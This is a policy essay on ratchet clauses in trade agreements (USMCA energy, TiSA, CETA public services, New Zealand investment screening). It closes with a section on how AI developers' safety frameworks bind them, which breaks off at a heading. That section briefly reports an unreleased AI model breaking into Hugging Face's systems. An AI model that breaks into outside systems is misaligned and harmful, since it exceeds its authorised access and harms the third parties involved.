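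López Obrador's first attempt to change the Constitution also failed in April 2022, because his coalition lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the lower house. In the 2024 elections, the coalition won two-thirds of the lower house but fell a few seats short in the Senate, where it passed the later amendment with the help of senators who had defected from the opposition. After that, the government no longer had to defend its policy against the constitutional rules of 2013.

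### Energy in the 2026 review

The USMCA required the three governments to review the agreement in July 2026 and decide whether to extend it for another 16 years. American companies had prepared complaints, and in November 2025 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, told the US trade representative that Mexico's state companies were breaking the agreement's rules on fair competition (Opportimes, *Mexican state-owned companies violate USMCA*, 2025). In June 2026, agriculture and energy were the main subjects of the second round of talks between the United States and Mexico (González, *EU y México debatirán sobre agricultura y energía*, 2026).

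The United States declined to extend the USMCA. The Rio Times' *Mexico Says USMCA Trade Pact Lasts 10 Years* (2026) reported that the agreement would still continue for ten more years, with annual reviews.

The 2024 energy reform was still in force after the July deadline. In *La reforma energética de 2024 enfrentará un escrutinio constante*, Gante (2026) expected the annual reviews to keep it under constant scrutiny. She noted that energy projects can take up to 30 years to recover their costs. A power plant built now could therefore outlast the agreement by two decades, even if no government withdraws early.

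The reviews may also change how investors enforce their rights. According to *México enfrenta la revisión del T-MEC con la protección a inversionistas* (Tapia, 2026), the United States expected the talks to reopen the rules on investor arbitration. Stronger arbitration would make the existing duties more expensive to break, even if the duties themselves stayed the same.

In the opinion article *La estrategia icónica de Washington contra México en el T-MEC*, Pech (2026) warned that the annual review could become a permanent way to pressure Mexico. Pech argued that energy is the most exposed sector because Mexico depends on the United States for more than 70% of its natural gas. That dependence would give Washington leverage even if no treaty contained a ratchet.

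### A price that nobody has collected

If the lock was meant to stop a later government from closing the market, it failed. Mexico gave CFE priority in 2021, put that priority into the Constitution in 2024 and set a minimum market share for CFE in 2025.

The ratchet could still have made Mexico pay for the reversal, as in Newfoundland, where the regulator kept its rule and Canada paid the oil companies. But it has been unclear what, if anything, Mexico would have to pay. The United States and Canada went more than two years without requesting a panel, and many investors had lost the strong arbitration rights that Mobil used. Mexico may have lost investment as companies cancelled projects or never proposed them, but a company deciding whether to build a power plant would have worried about the new rules even without a ratchet.

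There is better evidence that the treaties gave the United States a bargaining point. Its 2022 complaint relied on the USMCA, and energy was a main subject of the talks four years later. But the rules on state companies support much the same complaint without a ratchet, and American negotiators could have demanded changes even if Mexico had broken no rule. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the United States was charging a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. A Mexican government that saw this might reasonably doubt that keeping its promises would protect it from American pressure.

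Mexico stopped short of restoring the old monopoly, perhaps partly because of the treaties. But CFE also needed help paying for new plants, and Gante describes the 2024 reform as an attempt to attract private capital. A government with that aim would have left room for private generators even without the treaties.

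## The Trade in Services Agreement and CETA: the dispute over public services

In Mexico, a new government restored much of a state company's dominance after its predecessor had opened the market. European unions and campaigners feared that treaties then under negotiation would stop their own governments from reversing market openings in water, health care or postal services. Their main targets were the Trade in Services Agreement (TiSA), which governments never finished, and the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada. Both contain a ratchet, but the clauses differ on the point that matters most for public services.

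### A ratchet limited to discrimination

A group of WTO members began talks on the Trade in Services Agreement (TiSA) in March 2013, after the WTO's own talks on services had failed. *Financial services liberalisation and TiSA* (Lang and Amarasekara, 2016), a study for the European Parliament, counted 23 participants that together accounted for about 70% of the world's services exports. They included the EU and the United States. The talks faltered after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016, according to *Trade Treaties, Privatization, & Austerity*.

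The negotiators chose a negative list for national treatment. For market access, they chose a GATS-style list, which names only the sectors a government agreed to open. A public monopoly breaches the market access duty because it limits the number of suppliers, even though it shuts out domestic and foreign firms alike.

The trade scholar Pierre Sauvé offered a likely reason for the split when he addressed the European Parliament's trade committee in March 2013. In *Dr. Jekyll or Mr. Hyde* (Sauvé 2013), he suggested that governments often find it easier to drop rules that discriminate against foreigners than limits on competition. He also tentatively proposed a ratchet, and warned that it could be more controversial than his other proposals.

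The ratchet clause appears in a draft dated 24 April 2015, which WikiLeaks published as *Trade in Services Agreement (TiSA) Core Text* (2015). Article II-2(2) is a standstill clause, which lets a government keep only the exceptions to national treatment that it maintains on the day the agreement takes effect. Under the ratchet in Article II-2(3), a government that has made such an exception less discriminatory "may not subsequently amend that measure in a way that increases the inconsistency". Article II-2(4) exempts any sector that a government lists in Section A of its schedule, so Section A works like Annex II in other treaties.

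None of these paragraphs applies to market access, which has its own article. The European Commission's *Trade in Services Agreement (TiSA) Factsheet* (2016) confirmed that the standstill and ratchet would cover only discrimination. Finance was a possible exception, because the EU had proposed a separate standstill on market access in that sector. But Lang and Amarasekara found that the EU's position was shifting and doubted that the proposal would survive.

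### Taking a sewage service back

Suppose a city has a public monopoly on sewage treatment when TiSA takes effect. The council later opens the work to competing private firms, domestic and foreign. Ten years later, bills have risen, and a new council wants the public monopoly back.

Under the TiSA draft, the ratchet would not stop a city from restoring its public sewage monopoly after trying private firms. The monopoly would exclude all private firms, foreign or domestic, so it would limit market access. It would be unlawful only if the country had committed to market access for sewage without reserving the right to a monopoly. The country would have made that choice when it signed, and the city's experiment with private firms would not have changed it.

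The result would be different if the new council threw out the foreign firms but let the local ones stay. That would be discrimination, and unless the country had listed sewage in Section A, the council could not exclude foreign firms again once it had let them in.

A foreign company could reply that the public operator is a domestic supplier, so any public monopoly discriminates in favor of a domestic supplier. The draft gives this argument some support, because it forbids treatment that changes "the conditions of competition" to the advantage of national suppliers. But the Commission's reading is more natural, because the draft names monopolies as a limit on market access and regulates their behavior in a separate article. Neither provision would make much sense if every monopoly already broke the national treatment rule.

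Caps on foreign ownership are harder to classify because they breach both duties. The EU, the United States and five other governments proposed listing such measures in both parts of the schedule. The ratchet would then probably have applied to a cap as a form of discrimination, even though it did not apply to market access.

### The democratic objection

Global Justice Now (2016), a British campaign group, accepted that TiSA would not force any country to privatise a service, but argued that once a government let foreign companies in, the decision would be much harder to reverse. The Trade Justice Movement's *Trade and services* likewise argues that, under several trade agreements, a later government will struggle to renationalise an industry that an earlier one has opened.

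Others included monopolies in the objection. ITUC (2016), the international trade union confederation, described the ban on monopolies alongside the standstill and the ratchet. Lola Sánchez Caldentey, a member of the European Parliament, wanted Parliament to state that the two clauses prevent countries from "reintroducing monopolies" (Parltrack, *Activities of Lola SÁNCHEZ CALDENTEY related to 2015/2233(INI)*). The April 2015 draft does not support this claim, because monopolies come under market access, which neither clause covered.

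Even so, the fear was widespread. More than three million people signed a European petition against TTIP, a trade deal the EU was negotiating with the United States. According to FEPS's *What is the problem with TTIP* (2016), one of the petition's main concerns was that the ratchet would make privatisation irreversible.

These complaints reflect a general argument that ratchets limit democracy. Voters who dislike a policy can elect a new government to undo it, but a ratchet removes that option for one class of policies. Unlike UNCTAD's warning about openings that turn out badly, this objection applies even if the opening worked as planned, because voters may later want something else.

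The usual reply is that every treaty binds later governments, and that parliaments agree to this when they ratify one. That is a good defense of a standstill, because legislators can read in the schedule exactly what they are locking in. It is a weaker defense of a ratchet, because legislators approve the rule but later governments decide, through ordinary laws or even a minister's regulation, what it locks in. The European Parliament could have rejected TiSA as a whole, but it would not have voted again each time a member state dropped a restriction.

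The ratchet also gives an advantage to parties that favour open markets, because they can bind their opponents by liberalising while in office, while parties that prefer restrictions can't bind anyone by adding them. Another member of the European Parliament, Alessia Mosca, proposed a standstill on national treatment "but no ratchet clause", according to Parltrack's *Activities of Alessia Maria MOSCA related to 2015/2233(INI)*. Her version would have kept the commitments that legislators could see and left later experiments with liberalisation reversible.

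A government can also leave a treaty, but it would then lose all the treaty's benefits to change its policy on one service. GATS members can give up less by changing their schedules and compensating the other members. The European Parliament's trade committee wanted the EU to keep that right under TiSA. The April 2015 draft has only a placeholder for the rules on changing schedules, so it is impossible to say how much a government would have had to give up for a reversal.

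### The exemptions for public services

The Commission answered the critics with a list of exemptions. The one that sounds broadest covers services supplied "in the exercise of governmental authority", but both the draft and CETA define these as services that are neither commercial nor in competition with other suppliers. *CETA and public services* (Puccio, Schöllmann and Sabbati, 2017), an analysis by the European Parliament's research service, explains that lawyers usually read this definition narrowly, to cover functions such as the police and the courts. The exemption would not help the city with the sewage works, because private firms were already competing there by the time the council wanted to restore the monopoly.

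The exemptions for particular sectors are more useful. The EU left publicly funded education, health and social services, and water distribution out of its TiSA offer. For water, according to the European Commission's *Services and investment in EU trade deals* (2016), the EU listed an exception to national treatment but didn't need one for market access, because it had made no promise on market access. The EU also stated in its offer that public utilities might be subject to public monopolies or exclusive rights, as Lang and Amarasekara noted.

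Cecilia Malmström, then the EU's trade commissioner, went further when she spoke to the Belgian parliament about TTIP. According to CESI's *Visit to the Belgian parliament*, she said that nothing in a trade deal would stop a country from taking health care into public ownership. The exemptions make that claim reasonable for health care, but it is less secure for the postal services that Global Justice Now worried about. The Commission's factsheet does not list postal services among the exclusions, although the entry for public utilities might have covered them.

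The European Parliament wanted firmer protection. Its trade committee asked the Commission to reject standstill and ratchet clauses for market access and for sensitive sectors, including public services, transport and finance (European Parliament, 2016). It also asked for enough flexibility to bring services back into public control, and for an exemption that would apply however a public service was provided or funded. Parliament adopted its resolution on 3 February 2016 by 532 votes to 131, with 36 abstentions (European Parliament, *Recommendations to the European Commission on the negotiations*, 2016).

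On market access, the draft of the previous April already contained most of what the committee asked for. Its demand on sensitive sectors went further, and the EU moved toward it in May 2016, when its revised offer exempted a wide range of financial services from the ratchet. At the same time, the Commission was defending the clause as a way to secure equal treatment for European firms abroad. The EU evidently valued the ratchet more for limiting its partners than for limiting its own financial rules.

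TiSA would have had no investor arbitration, so only another government could have challenged a breach of its ratchet clause. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Backdoor for Investor-State Disputes in TiSA* warned that investors might use a TiSA breach as evidence of unfair treatment in a claim under a separate investment treaty. That would help only investors covered by such a treaty, who would still have to persuade a tribunal that the breach amounted to unfair treatment.

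### CETA applies the ratchet to monopolies

The EU and Canada signed CETA on 30 October 2016 and have applied most of it provisionally since 21 September 2017, according to the International Trade Compliance Update. Its ratchet uses NAFTA's formula. An amendment must not reduce a measure's conformity "with Articles 8.4 through 8.8", according to the text in Lewik's *Article 8.15 Reservations and exceptions CETA*.

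CETA's market access duty, Article 8.4, bans monopolies and exclusive suppliers. The Commission's main defense of TiSA, that the ratchet affects only discrimination, therefore does not work for CETA.

| What the new council does | TiSA draft of April 2015 | CETA |
|---|---|---|
| Restores a public monopoly that excludes all private firms | Outside the ratchet; unlawful only if the country promised market access without reserving monopolies | Blocked by the ratchet if the old monopoly was protected under Annex I; allowed if Annex II covers it |
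| Excludes foreign firms but keeps local private ones | Blocked, unless the sector is in Section A | Blocked, unless Annex II covers it |
| Sets stricter pollution limits for every firm | Allowed | Allowed |

Scott Sinclair, a Canadian trade researcher, showed that the first row could matter in practice. In the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Flimsy CETA declaration leaves public services, water policy vulnerable*, he pointed out that Canada listed drinking water in Annex II but not sewage. A general entry in Annex I protects existing local monopolies, but the ratchet applies to it. He argued that if a Canadian city opened its sewage monopoly to competition, neither the city nor any later government could restore the monopoly without breaking the treaty.

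That is probably right if the city lets several firms compete. It is less clear when the city gives one company an exclusive contract, which is the more common kind of privatisation. There is still only one supplier, so the city has not obviously brought its rules closer to the market access duty. It could argue that taking the work back when the contract ends does not change how far its rules conform to that duty. On this reading, a Canadian city could try a private operator and still be able to return the service to public hands, as long as it did not open the market to competitors.

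European cities have more freedom. The EU's first entry in Annex II lets governments create public monopolies, or grant exclusive rights, in services "considered as public utilities at a national or local level". Puccio and colleagues explain that the entry's list of examples is open-ended and that only telecommunications and computer services are excluded. The entry covers investment but not services sold across borders. Article 8.15(2) contains the same exemption for Annex II sectors as NAFTA and the CPTPP, and Puccio and colleagues say in a footnote that stricter measures are allowed, so their description of Annex II as subject to a standstill appears to be a mistake.

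Beyond monopolies, protection varies by country. The EU's Annex II entry for health services leaves out privately funded hospitals, ambulances and residential care. Finland and Malta added their own entries for all three, while Germany did so only for hospitals. A German government would therefore have less freedom than a Finnish one to favor local ambulance companies over foreign ones.

Annex I covers existing measures, but it is not always stricter in practice. One EU entry lets governments restrict who may buy a state-owned hospital, school or social service. It treats restrictions adopted later as existing measures, so governments can still add new ones.

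### The promise to let governments take services back

After large protests against CETA, the governments signed a statement on how to interpret it, the *Joint Interpretative Instrument on the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)* (Global Affairs Canada). In section 4(c), they promised that CETA would not prevent governments from "bringing back under public control services that governments had chosen to privatise".

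The statement has some legal force because the governments made it under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out what a tribunal must consider when interpreting a treaty. The statement would matter most where CETA's wording is vague. For example, if a tribunal had to decide whether a bus network was a "public utility", section 4(c) would be a good reason to say yes.

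The statement helps less where the treaty is clear, as with Canadian sewage. A table at the end links section 4 to specific parts of CETA, including Article 8.15 and the reservations in both annexes. This suggests the governments were describing the freedom those provisions already gave them. A city without a suitable reservation is therefore unlikely to gain one from a sentence summarising the existing reservations.

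Sinclair, working from a leaked draft that contained the same sentence, considered the promise false for sectors without a market access reservation. But he thought it might encourage tribunals to read the EU's entry for public utilities more generously.

The word "prevent" also leaves open whether a government must pay compensation when it takes a service back. In the Newfoundland case, Canada could keep its rule but had to pay for it. Section 4(c) does not exempt governments from such payments, and another part of the statement only caps compensation at the investor's loss.

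### Can investors enforce CETA's ratchet?

On 15 November 2016, Canada's chief CETA negotiator, Steve Verheul, told Canadian members of parliament that there was "not really a provision" for investors to bring challenges over the ratchet. He said investment disputes would instead concern national treatment, most-favoured-nation treatment, performance requirements, fair treatment and expropriation (openparliament.ca, 2016).

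The treaty supports him in the case of a restored monopoly. Article 8.2(4), in Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*, bars investors from arbitrating claims under Section B of the investment chapter, which contains the market access duty. A French company shut out of a Canadian city's sewage market could not ask a tribunal to enforce that duty. It would have to persuade the EU to bring a case against Canada.

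Section B also contains the ban on performance requirements, so Verheul was wrong to include them in his list. A European oil company could not use CETA to bring a claim like the one Mobil won under NAFTA.

His answer is least convincing for discrimination. Suppose a European country has listed in Annex I a law that charges foreign-owned waste companies €50,000 for a yearly licence and local ones €10,000. The government cuts the foreign fee to €10,000 and later raises it back to €50,000. A Canadian company that already operates there could claim that the increase breaks national treatment. Article 8.2(4) blocks national treatment claims about setting up or buying a business, but not about running one.

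The government would answer that Annex I protects the fee. The tribunal would then have to apply the ratchet test by comparing the new fee with the one just before it, and the government would lose. The company would have sued over national treatment, and Verheul may have meant only that nobody can sue over the ratchet by itself. That is also true of NAFTA, because the clause only limits an exemption. But his answer would have misled an MP who took it to mean that the ratchet could never decide an investor's case.

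Investors who lose a public contract can also claim that a government breached its duties on fair treatment and expropriation, which do not depend on the ratchet. Sinclair noted that governments cannot make reservations against these duties, so even an Annex II entry gives no protection from such claims. Article 8.9 narrows the risk by stating that a change in the law does not breach these duties merely because it reduces an investor's profits. A city may have to pay compensation if it cancels a contract early, but it faces little risk if it waits for the contract to expire.

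Vilnius faced this kind of pressure when it decided to take back its district heating from a subsidiary of the French company Veolia. Veolia demanded €100 million in damages, but the city went ahead in 2017, according to the Transnational Institute's *The 835 reasons not to sign trade and investment agreements*. Veolia's demand relied on investor protection rules, which can make a reversal expensive whether or not a treaty contains a ratchet.

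Investors cannot yet use either route, because CETA applies only provisionally. The Council decision published on EUR-Lex puts the market access duty, national treatment and the ratchet into effect for foreign direct investment, but leaves out the investor tribunal and the duties on fair treatment and expropriation. Until the remaining countries ratify CETA, only Canada and the EU can enforce its ratchet, and only against each other.

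## How governments respond to a ratchet

In the five treaty cases, the cost of tightening a rule depended more on who could bring a claim than on the wording of the clause.

### The five cases compared

| Case | What the treaty locked | Who could enforce it | Did the government tighten anyway? | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland oil | The light research duties in two approved plans | The oil companies, through arbitration | Yes, in 2004 | About C$19 million for 2004 to 2012, plus liability for later years |
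| Film and television quotas | Korea's 73 days and Australia's 55% | Mainly the United States | No | None |
| Vietnam's airline cap | Foreign ownership of up to 34%, from January 2022 | Investors and other CPTPP governments | No | None |
| Mexican electricity | Arguably, the market opening of 2013 | The United States, Canada and some investors | Yes, in 2021, 2024 and 2025 | No ruling or award over the ratchet, but pressure in trade talks |
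| Public services under CETA | Markets that a government opens later, unless Annex II covers them | Only the EU and Canada so far | No known case | None |

Canada and Mexico both tightened their rules and kept the stricter versions. Canada had to pay because Mobil and Murphy could bring a claim without persuading the US government to act. The award was roughly C$2 million a year before interest, which a federal government can easily afford. Far more money was at stake in Mexico, but the main complainants were governments, and they went more than two years without requesting a panel.

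No tribunal applied the amendment clause itself against a government in any of these cases. The Newfoundland award rested on a disputed reading of the rule on subordinate measures, and nobody has tested the claim about Mexico's opening.

The table also can't show how often a ratchet works as intended. A government that quietly drops a plan because of the clause causes no dispute, so two open reversals are poor evidence that the clause is weak. Governments' actions before a ratchet binds them are more revealing, because ministers often explain them in public.

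### Keeping sensitive sectors out

The simplest precaution is to list a sector in Annex II, as Australia did with its television quotas in its agreement with the United Kingdom. But an entry protects only what the negotiators thought to include. Canada's CETA entry for drinking water, for example, does not cover sewage.

A government can also refuse to sign. *Implications of the Trade in Services Agreement (TiSA) for Developing Countries* (Stephenson, Ragoussis and Sotelo, 2016) quotes an unnamed Indian official who rejected TiSA's standstill clause, its ratchet clause, and a promise to pass on concessions from future trade deals. The official called them "difficult to commit because our policies are still evolving". UNCTAD gave a similar warning in 2006. Since the official objected to all three clauses together, it isn't clear how much the ratchet mattered.

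The ratchet did not put off every emerging economy. China applied to join the Trade in Services Agreement talks in September 2013, but its application stalled because the United States and Japan doubted that it would open its markets far enough.

### New Zealand tightens before the deadline

A government can still add restrictions between signing a treaty and being bound by it. New Zealand used this period to limit foreign home ownership.

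On 31 October 2017 New Zealand's new prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced that foreigners living abroad would no longer be able to buy existing houses. The next morning her trade minister, David Parker, explained the hurry by saying, "If you don't do it now, you can never do it," according to RNZ's *Foreign home-buyers ban* (2017). He was referring to the TPP, which governments were then reworking into the CPTPP.

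New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) set out the legal position in its *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) National Interest Analysis* (2018). Once the treaty applied, New Zealand could not ban buyers from other member countries. But its Overseas Investment Act already required foreigners to obtain consent before buying "sensitive" land, so the government classed residential land as sensitive. If this change took effect before the treaty did, it would count as an existing measure.

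New Zealand's new rules on overseas home buyers came into force on 22 October 2018, according to UNCTAD's *Prevention of certain people from overseas from buying residential property* (2018). The CPTPP took effect ten weeks later, on 30 December. New Zealand Legislation's *Overseas Investment (CPTPP) Amendment Regulations 2018* (2018) loosened the thresholds for buying businesses the same day. The treaty required New Zealand to double the value at which most private CPTPP investors need approval to buy a business, from NZ$100 million to NZ$200 million, and New Zealand may not lower that figure for them again.

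Parker treated forests the same way. Scoop's *Forestry cutting rights to be added to overseas investment regime* reported in March 2018 that he wanted to screen foreign purchases of long-term rights to cut timber, which he considered little different in effect from a lease. He said that acting before the treaty applied would "preserve policy options for future governments". The Treasury's *Reform of the Overseas Investment Act 2005* (2020) confirmed that the government had to complete the housing and forestry changes before ratifying the CPTPP.

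A treaty meant to reduce restrictions therefore gave a government a reason to add some. Parker admitted that his party had no "perfect evidence" that foreign buyers had contributed much to rising house prices, and he did not expect the ban to have a large effect on the market at the time. A government with such weak evidence could normally have waited for better data, but this one would have lost the power to act if it had waited.

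Ardern's party wanted the housing ban anyway, so the treaty probably affected its timing more than the decision. The forestry rule is better evidence, because Parker justified it by what later governments might want. But he exaggerated when he said "never". According to MFAT, New Zealand could still introduce some kinds of discriminatory property tax under the CPTPP, so a later government could have made houses more expensive for foreigners without banning them from buying.

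Australian and Singaporean buyers are largely exempt from New Zealand's ban because of international commitments the country had already made.

A plain standstill would have created the same deadline, because it also fixes the starting point at entry into force. Early tightening is worth more under a standstill, because a government that raises its starting level *r*₀ before the treaty takes effect can return to that level at any time. Under a ratchet, it can do so only until it first loosens the rule.

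### Buying time

Vietnam negotiated a three-year exception from the CPTPP's ratchet. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which links fifteen Asia-Pacific countries, goes further. It delays the ratchet in its investment chapter until January 2027, five years after the agreement took effect, and exempts Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines entirely.

A delay encourages a government to try its riskiest reforms early, while it can still undo them. Vietnam raised its airline cap in the first year of its exception, which fits this pattern, although there is no sign that the exception was the reason. A delay also gives officials a reason to review everything they have loosened shortly before the delay ends. Vietnam's trade ministry sent its warning to other ministries four months too late for such a review.

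### Loosening only what a successor could tighten

In 2024 a different New Zealand government wanted to make foreign investment easier. How it did so is the best evidence that a government will avoid loosening a rule if a ratchet would stop it from tightening the rule again.

A screening law's scope determines which purchases need consent, and officials use its criteria to grant or refuse that consent. According to MFAT, the CPTPP lets New Zealand make the criteria stricter or more lenient. But The Treasury wrote in 2020 that the country's international obligations prevented it from widening the scope. A government could therefore tighten criteria it had relaxed, but might not be able to resume screening a type of asset once it had stopped.

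In the Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024), officials preferred a system that screened only for risks to national security and public order, which would probably have removed many assets from screening. Ministers chose to keep screening everything on the existing list, but to presume that an investment could go ahead unless it threatened the national interest.

LINZ, which runs the screening, says Cabinet kept the scope "in order that the Government retains the legal option" of screening all these investments. The Treasury likewise rated the ministers' design as more flexible, partly because it left "policy space to reintroduce tighter screening".

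Cabinet's principle does not mention a ratchet, and the Treasury withheld its legal advice from the published analysis, so the connection to a ratchet is an inference, though a reasonable one. New Zealand's parliament can restore a domestic rule at any time, so a fear of losing the legal option makes most sense if a treaty would prevent this. But ministers may have wanted to keep the power in the Act so that they could use it without passing a new law. Public unease about foreigners owning farmland was another reason not to remove land from the list.

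David Seymour, the minister in charge, had argued against restrictions in 2017, calling it wrong to stop people selling their homes to the highest bidder. Yet in November 2025 he assured parliament that his bill kept the screening as broad as before, as recorded in Scoop's *Overseas Investment (National Interest Test And Other Matters) Amendment Bill* (2025). Of the 3,504 public submissions on the bill, 183 expressed fear that international obligations would make the changes irreversible.

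Kelsey, in *Why has a bill to relax foreign investment rules had so little scrutiny?*, shared that concern. She argued that a ratchet would lock in any further liberalisation, but that another annex in New Zealand's trade agreements might still allow changes to the rules and criteria. She was uncertain which reading would prevail, and criticised the government for not addressing the question in its official documents. The main changes took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Petersen and Shewan (2026) in *Major overseas investment reforms set to commence*.

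The government relaxed the ban on foreign home buyers in a similar way. According to the Treasury's *Supplementary Analysis Report* (2025), holders of certain investor visas may now buy or build one home worth more than NZ$5 million, but they must still apply for consent. About 0.5% of the country's homes are worth that much. Ministers ruled out an exemption because they had promised to keep the ban, and the Treasury does not attribute the choice to a treaty. But because these homes remain within the scope of the law, a later government would have a better chance of tightening the conditions again than if they had been exempted.

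When a government keeps a restriction in case it needs it later, investors bear the expense. Before the reform, the most common application fees ranged from NZ$33,800 to NZ$38,800, and a full assessment of an investment's benefits cost up to NZ$141,900, plus lawyers' bills. Yet the government hardly ever used its power to refuse some of these applications. In 2018 MFAT noted that officials had not refused one involving only business assets in decades. A ratchet can therefore keep a little-used restriction in force, because repealing it would be permanent and keeping it costs the government almost nothing.

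There is much less evidence that governments refuse to loosen a rule at all. Neither the unchanged film and television quotas nor Vietnam's debate over its airline cap is a clear example.

### What empirical studies have measured

Data from many countries could show whether these examples are typical, but economists have mostly studied other questions.

Marchetti and Roy (2013), in *The TISA Initiative*, scored the market openings promised by the 23 participants in the TiSA talks. They found that the best terms each participant had offered in any bilateral or regional agreement went much further than its GATS commitments. Their index measures only promises, so it does not show whether a government changed its laws as a result, or whether it would have tightened them without a treaty. In a footnote, they remark that a ratchet "could have significant impact", but they do not examine this. They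 also cite an estimate that TiSA might be worth €15.6 billion to the EU and €10.4 billion to the United States, but this is for the whole agreement rather than any single clause.

Stephenson and colleagues expected TiSA to have substantial effects because it would lock in reforms that governments had made on their own. They relied partly on the gap between what countries had promised and how open their markets actually were. That gap doesn't show how likely governments were to tighten their rules. If reversals are rare even without a lock, the lock is worth less to investors than the gap suggests.

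Research on investment has a similar limitation. The Treasury cites an OECD working paper by Mistura and Roulet as evidence that countries receive more foreign investment when they relax their restrictions. That supports opening a market, but it doesn't show whether investors respond more strongly when a government cannot reverse the opening, which the case for a ratchet depends on. The Treasury also found that evidence of benefits from the extra investment was mixed for developed countries and scarce for New Zealand.

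None of this work isolates the effect of the ratchet. That would require comparing governments under a ratchet with similar governments under a standstill. RCEP offers a possible comparison because five of its members are exempt from the ratchet, but those five are probably the governments that worried most about losing control, so they might have behaved differently in any case. Comparing Annex I sectors with Annex II sectors in one country has the same flaw, because governments use Annex II for the sectors they expect to restrict.

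A better study would follow the same governments before and after January 2027, when RCEP's investment ratchet starts. But most of the countries it will bind already have a ratchet in another agreement, so its start may change little for them.

### When a reform is worth trying

Without such data, a simple model can at least show how much a lock might matter. Suppose a government is considering opening a market for ten periods. With probability *p*, the reform succeeds and produces a gain of 1 per period. Otherwise it produces a loss of 2 per period, and the failure becomes obvious after one period.

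If the government can reverse the reform, it does so as soon as it sees the failure, and loses only 2. Success brings 10 in total. The reform is worth trying if

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 1/6.

Under a ratchet, the government has to live with a failure for all ten periods and loses 20. The condition becomes

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 2/3.

This ignores the extra money that investors may commit when they trust a reform to last. If the lock doubles the gain from success, the condition is

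20*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 1/2.

| Rule | Total gain from success | Total loss from failure | Worth trying if *p* exceeds | Expected value when *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 10 | 2 | 1/6 | 4 |
| Locked | 10 | 20 | 2/3 | −5 |
| Locked, with the gain doubled | 20 | 20 | 1/2 | 0 |

The lock thus turns a reform with an even chance of success from a good bet into a bad one. If the lock also doubled the gain, the government would break even on average. The lock would have to multiply the gain by ten to bring the threshold back down to 1/6.

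The lock does help with reforms that are likely to work. If it doubles the gain, a government choosing between the two rules would prefer the lock when *p* exceeds 9/14, or about 64%. At 80%, the locked reform is worth 12 and the reversible one 7.6. This result fits the OECD's confidence in opening markets, but the new regulators UNCTAD had in mind have less reason to be confident.

In the model, a government cannot break the lock, but Canada could keep its stricter rule and pay compensation. Suppose a government reverses a failed reform after one period and then pays investors 0.5 in each of the other nine. Its loss is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to about 39%. If nobody collects compensation, as in Mexico so far, the threshold returns to 1/6. But investors are unlikely to spend more because of a lock that governments can ignore without paying, so the doubled gain would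 disappear.

If the government takes four periods to recognise a failure, the loss from a reversible reform rises to 8 and its threshold to 4/9. A three-period exception, like Vietnam's three years, would then be useless because the ratchet would apply before the government knew the result.

The figures are only illustrative. No study supports setting the loss from a failure at twice the gain from a success, and the true ratio may be much higher or lower. The model also assumes that a reform either works or fails from the start. A market opening might go well for years and then cause trouble in a financial crisis, in which case an early trial would give the government false confidence.

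The model also omits ways to limit the damage. A government can open a market in small steps, or repair some failures with rules that apply equally to domestic and foreign firms. Both options make a locked reform less risky than the threshold of 2/3 implies. On the other hand, the model also omits the bargaining power that UNCTAD expected governments to lose under a ratchet.

The model's largest omission is politics. It treats the government as one decision-maker that bears all the gains and losses, but the party that opens a market may be out of office when the results arrive. If that party expects its opponents to close the market again even after a success, it may value the ratchet for preventing that. It might then loosen restrictions more under a ratchet than without one, even when the chance of success is well below 2/3.

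## What binds AI developers to their safety measures today

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised several times.

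### Law, promise and practice

A developer's safety measures have three levels: what the law requires, what the developer promises in its framework, and what it does in practice. Over-performance is anything it does beyond its promises.

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer also repeats the tests every month after release, which it never promised to do, the monthly tests are over-performance.

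If safety could be measured on a single scale, let ℓ be the legal minimum, *f*ₜ the developer's promise at time *t*, and *p*ₜ its practice. American state law requires

*p*ₜ ≥ *f*ₜ ≥ ℓ.

It does not require the developer's promises or practices to stay at least as strong as they were in the previous period, so the developer may lower its promise or stop the monthly tests.

OpenAI's response to two events in the summer of 2026 is a larger example. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to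 release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It also extended automated monitoring to more of its training and testing, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI described its new approach as going beyond the Preparedness Framework, which it planned to revise. But it may have already promised some of these measures. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, and the framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model. Whether a measure goes beyond what a developer has promised can therefore depend on a test result that the developer does not yet have.

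### What each law adds

Five bodies of law bear on whether a developer may weaken its framework or drop an extra measure.

| Law | In force | May a developer weaken its framework? | Must it continue extra measures? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes, on the same terms | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
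| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | Yes, on the same terms | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025 | Yes, if the remaining risk is acceptable | Not directly | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US consumer law | Long established | Yes, for the future | No, but it may not mislead people about them | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it |

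### California's rule on revision

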